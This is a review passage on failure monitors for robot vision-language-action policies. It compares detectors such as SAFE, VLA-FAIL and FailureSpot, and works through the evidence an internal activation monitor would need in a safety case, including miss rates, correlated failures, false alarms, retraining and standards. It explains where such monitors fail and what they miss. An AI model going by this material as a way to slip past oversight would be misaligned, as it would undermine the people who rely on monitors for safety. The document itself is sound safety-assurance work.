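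Gu and colleagues used a version of the method whose threshold changes during a run. On unseen tasks, false alarms stayed close to the chosen limit in two of their five tests and exceeded it in the other three. Podolinsky and colleagues applied the simple version to their own detector with a limit of 20%. The average false-alarm rate was 19.2% on seen tasks, as the theory predicts, but 37.2% on unseen tasks.

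The calculation also gives no information about missed failures, because it includes no failed runs. A detector that outputs random numbers would get the same guarantee. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it would flag about 10% of successful runs and about 10% of failed ones, so it would miss about 90% of failures. An assessor who reads "calibrated at 90%" in a safety case could easily mistake this for the share of failures the monitor catches.

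### Doing without failed runs

Collecting examples of failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses no failure data. It combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one's score exceeds its threshold.

One, an internal monitor, calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its training data. The other compares successive plans and is an external monitor, because it uses only the policy's outputs. A VLA plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part, and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Suppose the old plan puts the hand at 30 cm at a certain moment and the new plan puts it at 36 cm. If the new plan moves the hand over a range of 12 cm, the mismatch is 6/12 = 0.5. The detector averages such mismatches and smooths them over time, because a robot may change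 its plan once for a good reason.

The team tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy and task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For the policy π0.5 on a block task that required precise movements, comparing plans scored 0.95, reading features scored 0.73, and combining the two scored 0.81. For X-VLA on a long drawer task, comparing plans scored 0.83, reading features scored 0.90, and combining the two scored 0.91.

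The reason to combine the two detectors is that nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur. But if each has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the pair may have a rate of up to 20%. The block task shows that a monitor with access to a policy's activations can do worse than one that only checks whether the robot's planned movements keep changing.

### When does a failure begin?

An alarm helps only if it comes before the damage. Gu and colleagues asked people to watch recordings of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

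The robot has hardly moved at that point, so the detector must be reacting to the scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan. It may be detecting that the task is hard, which could be useful, but judging the figure requires knowing what share of successful runs SAFE flagged equally early.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, think the fault lies in SAFE's labels, which mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including early steps in which the robot is doing well. They went through the LIBERO-10 runs of the same three policies frame by frame and marked where each failure began. Their detector trains first on rough labels derived from the planned movements, then on exact labels for a selection of runs equal in number to 15% of those from the seen tasks.

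On unseen tasks with π0, the detector separated failing steps from normal ones with a score of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE on the same test. It had no such advantage with OpenVLA, where its better version scored 0.665 and SAFE's better version scored 0.677. The step-by-step measure may also overstate how well all the detectors work. Every step after the mistake counts as a failure, and failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that counted time would again score well. Ma and colleagues describe no correction like the one in *SAFE*.

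Their rough labels are also flawed. The researchers say that a frozen robot may be failing, but their formula adds up the sizes of the planned movements, so with positive weights a robot that stands still looks safe. Trained on these labels alone, the detector scored 0.307 on unseen tasks with π0, far below chance. The exact labels evidently corrected this.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. On unseen LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, the first version of SAFE scored 0.735 in its own paper and 0.545 in the test by Ma and colleagues. They trained it on three tasks and tested it on seven, the reverse of the original split, and did not equalize run lengths in the same way.

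Podolinsky and colleagues label steps in the opposite way from Ma and colleagues, marking every step before the mistake as a warning and leaving out everything after it. They argue that a detector trained on later steps learns what a failed task looks like, when it should learn what comes before the failure.

They tested this on LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark, and kept whole skills, such as pushing buttons, out of training. They measured the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

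| Detector | Score on unseen skills |
|---|---|
| Trained on steps before the mistake | 39.0% |
| Same network, every step of a failed run labelled as failure | 21.6% |
| Same network, steps from shortly before the mistake onwards labelled as failure | 17.0% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 30.1% |
| FailureSpot | 19.6% |

The labels clearly matter for this network, but they can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE-LSTM also labels every step of a failed run as a failure and scored 30.1%. The FailureSpot figure deserves some caution because the code was not public and Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper. On a real arm with an unseen task, their own detector scored 25.8% and SAFE-LSTM 25.1%, both only slightly better than random alarms.

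### Putting a limit on misses

To limit misses, a developer needs failed runs with a known time of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used 92 to 120 failed runs and 66 to 90 successful ones for each calibration on LIBERO-X. They test many thresholds against two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures that are missed or flagged too late. They accept a threshold only if its results on these runs would be very unlikely if it broke either limit. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

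They repeated this 14 times, with ten different sets of unseen tasks. For each false-alarm limit, the table gives the highest rate of timely detection that the method could guarantee with 90% confidence in at least half of the 14 cases.

| False-alarm limit | Guaranteed timely detection | Cases with a valid threshold | False-alarm limit held on unseen tasks | Detection rate held on unseen tasks |
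|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On seen tasks, both limits held in every case with a valid threshold. This is an advance because it gives assessors a number for missed failures, but the number is poor. A monitor allowed to interrupt one successful run in five is guaranteed to catch only 35% of failures in time. In practice, it caught 58% on seen tasks and 37% on unseen tasks.

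The guarantee also depends on the failure times, which Gemini, Google's AI model, set from video. If Gemini marks a mistake two seconds late, an alarm that came one second after the actual mistake counts as timely.

Gemini also sorted the failures into ten types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object, and the detector learned to predict the type when it raises an alarm. A robot could use this prediction to choose between retrying and calling for help. The next table shows how often the detector's top prediction was correct, averaged so that rare and common types count equally. The researchers first merged the rarest types.

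| What was new in the unseen tasks | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 34.2% | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| The combination of skill, object and layout | 35.6% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| The skill | 33.6% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| The task, on a real arm | 54.3% | 21.7% | 20.0% |

On the real arm, the detector identified the correct type more than half the time on tasks it had seen, but rarely did better than chance on an unseen one. The true type was among its top three predictions in 70.4% of cases, compared with 60% by chance. That accuracy is too low for a robot to rely on when deciding whether to let go of an object.

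### Features with a stated meaning

A score of 0.7 from any of these detectors means that the features resemble those of earlier failures, but an assessor can't tell from the score which property of the scene is responsible. Two approaches are meant to connect such scores to something a person can check.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines conditions with reference images. To express "the gripper is not holding the object", an engineer supplies pictures of that situation. A vision network turns each picture and each new camera frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The condition counts as true while the frame's embedding is close enough to that of a reference picture.

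In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.409, and over four frames the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition holds for the first three frames and fails in the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object.

Engineers can then combine conditions using temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For instance, they could require that once the gripper holds an object, it doesn't let go until the object is over the deposit box. An assessor can read this rule and look at the pictures it is based on.

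The embeddings come from a separate, pretrained vision network, not the robot's policy. The developer can retrain the policy without changing the monitor, but the monitor can't detect a problem inside the policy until it affects what the camera sees. The monitor's logical conditions are also less exact than they appear. Two images may have close embeddings because both show an empty gripper or because both show the same table in the same light. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness need not match the intended distinction, so they calibrate the thresholds on data.

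The other approach is to decode physical quantities from images. A developer trains a small network to estimate quantities such as the distance between the robot and a person and how fast that distance is shrinking. An ordinary rule then uses the estimates. The factory arm in the earlier example had to begin stopping when a person was 2.31 m away. An estimate of 2.5 m with a possible error of 0.3 m would have to trigger the stop, because the person might be only 2.2 m away.

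An assessor can check such a decoder's estimates with a tape measure, but can't check a failure score that way. Some decoders read the policy's own activations, so retraining the policy may make the estimates less accurate, and the developer has to measure the errors again. Others use a separate network, which is a second perception system with its own blind spots. Kapoor and colleagues consider such extra modules brittle and note that engineers may need to add another for each new concept they want to express.

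### Task failure and harm

The task-failure detectors in this section are all judged against whether the robot completes its task. If the robot drops a plastic cup on the floor, the run counts as a failure, although nobody is hurt. One of SAFE's real-world tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the arm swung the knife past someone's fingers before putting it on the plate, the run would count as a success.

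Even a perfect detector of task failure would give the run with the knife a low score, because the task succeeded. Calibration could make the problem worse. If the developer sets the threshold using successful runs that include some in which the arm bumped into a person and carried on, most runs of that kind will pass without an alarm.

The ten failure types that Podolinsky and colleagues use include knocking over an object, pressing a button without effect and running out of time, but not injuring a person. Ma and colleagues mark a failure when the robot stops making progress towards its goal. These definitions suit a developer who wants a more useful robot. For a safety claim, someone would have to label runs by contact force, distance from people or what the robot was holding, and collect enough dangerous runs to learn from. They would need to collect those runs with dummies or in simulation,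 then show that the policy's activations look the same around real people.

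## Can an internal monitor support a safety claim? A worked argument

Suppose a developer has collected and labelled enough dangerous runs to train an internal monitor and wants to cite that monitor in a safety case. The example below is invented and uses round numbers.

A delivery robot's learned policy makes one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of operation. The authority accepts at most one accident per million hours. An internal monitor reads the policy's activations and triggers a fallback, which always prevents the accident if the alarm comes in time. The accident rate is then

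accident rate = policy's failure rate × monitor's miss rate

One per million hours is 1% of one per 10,000 hours, so the monitor may miss at most 1% of the dangerous failures.

### What it takes to show a 1% miss rate

To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, the monitor must catch 299 failures without a miss, because 0.99^299 is just below 5%. The rule of three gives about 300.

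The failures must be independent, so ten failures at the same kerb on one rainy afternoon count for little more than one. They must also be representative, with each kind of failure as common in the test as in real operation.

If the developer waits for failures to occur in operation, collecting 299 of them takes about 3 million hours. If the developer instead ignores the monitor's score and runs the monitored robot long enough to prove the target, that also takes 3 million hours without an accident. With a perfect fallback, an accident happens exactly when the monitor misses a failure, so the developer is looking for the same event in both tests, and the monitor makes the robot safer without shortening the test.

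The test is also hard to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half of what the target allows, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 failures. If it misses one, the developer needs 473 failures in total, which take 4.7 million hours to collect.

The policy's failure rate is uncertain too. If the developer estimated it from ten failures in 100,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as one per 5,900 hours. The monitor could then miss at most 0.59% of failures, and the developer would need to show it catching 507 failures without a miss.

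To save time, the developer has to cause failures on purpose. They can run the policy through thousands of simulated scenes, or have a team in a test hall dim the lights or push the robot. At ten failures a day, the developer would have 299 within a month. But the developer then has to argue in the safety case that the provoked failures represent the real ones, and there are few real failures to compare them with. A hundred robots running day and night would produce about seven a month. Even if the monitor caught all seven, the developer could only conclude that it misses less than 35% of real failures.

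### When the policy and the monitor fail together

A policy may fail because it represents the scene wrongly. For example, a person lying on the pavement at dusk might produce almost the same activations as a heap of leaves. If the training data contained many heaps of leaves, a monitor that compares activations with those from training would raise no alarm, and the robot would drive on.

Suppose that 5% of dangerous failures have a cause like this and the monitor misses all of them, while it misses 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is

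0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The robot would have 5.95 accidents per million hours, about six times the target. Improving the monitor's performance on the other failures would hardly help, because the shared cause alone accounts for five accidents per million hours.

A representative test would reveal the problem, since about 15 of the 299 failures would have the shared cause. A test that provokes failures with dimmed lights and sudden pushes might miss it, because these tend to produce unusual activations, which an internal monitor detects most easily. Even if the monitor detected all 299 provoked failures, the released robot could still exceed the target sixfold.

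### A hundred false alarms for every failure

Suppose the monitor also raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there are 100 false alarms and one dangerous failure, so about 99% of the alarms are false even if the monitor catches every failure.

An unnecessary stop is only a nuisance on an empty pavement, but it can be dangerous halfway across a road. If one in 10,000 unnecessary stops causes an accident, false alarms alone cause one accident per million hours, which is all the target allows. The claim that the fallback always works must therefore also cover these stops.

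The developer could send the alarms to a remote operator instead. With 1,000 robots in service, operators would receive ten false alarms an hour and might stop checking them closely. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures, and the developer would have to repeat the 299-failure test at the new threshold.

### What retraining does to the evidence

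Retraining the policy changes its activations, so the developer has to retrain the monitor or reset its thresholds, then test it again on the new policy's failures.

Recorded scenes can help. Suppose the developer reruns the 299 old failures in simulation and the new policy handles 250 of them correctly. That leaves only 49 failures for testing the monitor, and catching all 49 would show a miss rate of no more than 5.9%. This weaker result might be enough, because if the new policy really fails only 49/299 as often as the old one, multiplying its failure rate by 5.9% still gives just under one accident per million hours.

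But that calculation assumes that the new policy has no new kinds of failure. The old failures can't reveal any, because a new failure may occur in a scene that the old policy handled correctly. If retraining adds one dangerous failure per 50,000 hours and the monitor misses half of these failures, there will be ten extra accidents per million hours.

Testing several monitors on the same failures also weakens the evidence. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a developer tries ten such monitors and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 40%.

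*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can limit repeated verification by writing a contract for each component, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. If an updated component meets the same contract and the other requirements at its interfaces, they may not have to verify the whole system again. This works well for an external monitor that receives distances in metres. An internal monitor depends on activations, and developers cannot guarantee that these will keep their meaning after retraining.

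### The case for statistical guarantees

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network can't reach a provable guarantee alone but might do so with a monitor. Like some monitors for perception networks, the paper's monitor draws boxes around recorded activations, but it uses separate boxes for correct and wrong decisions. It rejects a new decision if the activations fall into a box for wrong ones.

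The guarantee has two parts. For each box, the developer uses the recorded decisions inside it to calculate a limit on the monitor's error. A separate calculation estimates how likely future inputs are to fall into any of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues left deriving a combined guarantee to future work.

The first part can require a lot of data. One tool they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the true error rate can exceed the observed one. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the developer needs

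ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 15,000

recorded decisions in every box. Even then, an error rate of 1% per decision is a long way from one accident per million hours, because the robot makes several decisions a second.

The guarantee would also hold only for the operating conditions that the data represent. Bensalem and colleagues accept that it is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but they consider such a proof infeasible in an open environment. If a shared cause may make the perception component fail at the same time as other components, they recommend reasoning about the current input as well as the network's average error.

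### Giving a weak monitor partial credit

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, make a more modest proposal. They put the results of testing and monitoring into a single formula:

p ≤ f × (1 − s − d) + s

Here p is the probability of an undetected dangerous error, and f is an upper limit on the network's failure rate in testing. The monitor's credit, d, is a lower limit on the share of failures it detects. The term s is the probability that the system is in use outside its intended scope, where the formula assumes the network always fails.

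Kläs and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises stop signs and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. The network fails on about 200 of 100,000 test images, and the monitor detects 85 of those failures, or 42.5%. Because they require 99.99% confidence, they credit the monitor with detecting only 30% of failures. With s at 0.05%, this credit raises the permitted failure rate in testing from 0.15% to 0.21%.

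Mislabelled test images can more than cancel the gain from the monitor. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the permitted rate drops from 0.21% to 0.11%.

This approach is useful to an assessor because it gives some credit to even a mediocre monitor. For a policy close to the target of one accident per million hours, a 30% credit would cut the accident-free testing required from 3 million hours to 2.1 million. The same credit would not help the delivery robot, whose policy fails 100 times too often and needs a credit of 99%.

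Kläs and colleagues would not give numerical credit to advanced detectors of inputs from outside the intended scope, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs with which to measure what share a detector catches. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. A satellite position check that shows whether a car has left Germany can be given numerical credit, because engineers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how often the check works.

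### Activations or meaningful states

Zheng and colleagues want monitors to target "semantically meaningful system states rather than opaque neural activations". Engineers can trace an alarm that a pedestrian is within the stopping distance to a safety requirement, which they can't do for an alarm that neuron 212 is unusually active. Zheng and colleagues warn that thresholds calibrated by testing provide empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

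But a neural network usually has to produce the meaningful states, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into them. They therefore want each component to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. An internal monitor could help trigger that report, so it could still have a supporting role under their approach.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend that engineers treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them with external guards. They prefer to build these guards from conventional software, because engineers can know exactly how it works. Their earlier paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), applied the same approach to systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to language models.

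They allow guards to use AI, since perception is difficult without it, but they want such guards to differ in design from the main software and be demonstrably more reliable. An internal monitor has trouble meeting the first condition because it takes its input from the network it checks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a related reason for keeping machine learning out of the guards in its worked example. The guards need more assurance than the learned sensor, and learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

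An internal monitor might at least warn of hazards that a conventional guard can't check, such as a misread hand signal, but someone would have to show that it does.

### Defenders of evidence from inside the network

The strongest defence of internal evidence comes from work on advanced AI in general. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates interpretability arguments, which use a model's internal computations as evidence, as potentially strong because they can take all of those computations into account, but it rates their present practicality as only weak to moderate. Probes, tools for finding a particular concept in a model's activations, are generally coarse, and some researchers doubt their robustness.

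That defence doesn't transfer easily to robots. *Safety Cases* argues that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere in the model. But a delivery robot can cause an accident without such reasoning if it mistakes a person for leaves. The network lacks a correct representation of the person, and an inspector looking for harmful plans would find none.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that testing a model's behaviour is not enough to understand it fully. This is a good reason to study activations, but it doesn't lower a monitor's miss rate. The review also stresses that some interpretability methods can support stronger claims than others.

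Internal evidence may be more useful during development than as a runtime safeguard. If engineers found that people lying down and heaps of leaves produce similar activations, they could collect more images of both and test the retrained policy on them. The safety case could then cite the test results without relying on the engineers' interpretation of the activations.

### What the standards ask of a monitor

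ISO/PAS 8800 calls for monitoring AI systems in operation and recommends deriving safety requirements from the weaknesses found, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). For instance, if a car's monitor raised alarms near people lying on the ground, engineers could require the system to detect such people.

The standard doesn't supply the miss rate, though. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's overall risk target down into error rates for the AI component, and argues that this hasn't been done for level 3 systems. For the delivery robot, breaking down the target took one division, because the robot has one policy, one monitor and a perfect fallback. In a real car, many components contribute to the same accident, and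 their errors may be correlated.

Developers can also claim more support from the standard than it gives. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its own monitor, FAME, as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as a contribution to the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 on operational monitoring. This is the developers' interpretation, not an assessor's finding. Their argument relies on formal specifications to link safety goals to the monitor's verdicts. A monitor that only compares activations with earlier ones has no formal specification to provide that link.

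ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification on functional safety and AI, applies beyond vehicles. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, covers AI inside a safety-related function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A hand-written distance check around a learned policy is a conventional safety function. A learned internal monitor that can stop the robot would be AI inside a safety function, so the developer would have to justify the monitor itself.

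The specification was still in development in 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April. An existing technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers similar topics. Its contents list, published by Standards Australia, includes both detection mechanisms for switching and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. Both fit a design that places a simple checker around a complex controller.

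### Four uses and the evidence each needs

How much a developer has to prove depends on the monitor's role in the safety case. The last column applies to the delivery robot and its target of one accident per million hours.

| Use of the internal monitor | Evidence needed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sole safeguard | A miss rate of at most 1% on representative failures, including those with shared causes | Not justified by current evidence |
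| One of several safeguards | The share it catches of the failures that the other safeguards miss | Reasonable as an extra, with little or no numerical credit |
| Detector of domain exit | Timely alarms for each named condition, such as fog | Realistic for conditions that the developer can test |
| Early-warning indicator in service | A link between changes in the alarm rate and problems on the road | Realistic, as long as no safety claim depends on silence |

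**Sole safeguard.** Published monitors are far from a 1% miss rate. One that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images missed 80% of errors. At that rate, the delivery robot would have 80 accidents per million hours. But if the worst a small indoor robot could do was scratch furniture, its owner might accept one scratch per 20,000 hours. For the same policy, a 50% miss rate would then be enough, and the developer could show this by testing the monitor on five representative failures, provided the monitor caught all five.

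**One of several safeguards.** Suppose an external distance check catches 90% of the delivery robot's dangerous failures. The internal monitor must then catch 90% of the rest, and catching 29 out of 29 would show this with 95% confidence. But all 29 must be failures that the distance check missed, and it misses only one in ten. The developer would need about 290 dangerous failures to find them, almost as many as if the internal monitor were the only safeguard.

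Testing both monitors on ordinary failures and multiplying their miss rates avoids this problem only if the two miss failures independently. If 5% of failures defeat both monitors, the robot still has at least five accidents per million hours, however well each monitor does on the rest. It is safer to base the numerical claim on the distance check alone and add the internal monitor for any other failures it may catch, provided that its false alarms do no harm.

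A domain-exit monitor detects when the vehicle leaves its operating domain, for example by entering fog. Fog is much more common than dangerous failures, so a developer can collect 299 foggy trips without waiting for 3 million hours. The trips should be on different days and in different places, because a thousand images from one trip are nearly the same test. The developer also has to measure how long the monitor takes to raise the alarm. After retraining, the developer can replay the recordings through the new network and check the monitor again within days.

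This evidence covers only the conditions in the recordings. A monitor that reliably detects fog may not react to smoke, and it gives no protection against errors in clear weather. A visibility sensor is the better choice if it can do the same job, because retraining the policy doesn't affect it.

The monitor could serve as an early-warning indicator in service, with its alarms going to the developer's engineers and not stopping the robot. With 1,000 robots working ten hours a day, the fleet would produce about 100 false alarms and one dangerous failure daily. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about ten in either direction by chance. A jump to 150 would therefore stand out within a day, and engineers could look for the cause, such as a new type of scooter on the pavements.

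The indicator would be much worse at revealing a more dangerous policy. If dangerous failures doubled, alarms would increase by at most one a day, which nobody would notice among the usual hundred. The developer would still need to investigate accidents and near-misses separately, and to measure the normal alarm rate again after every retraining.
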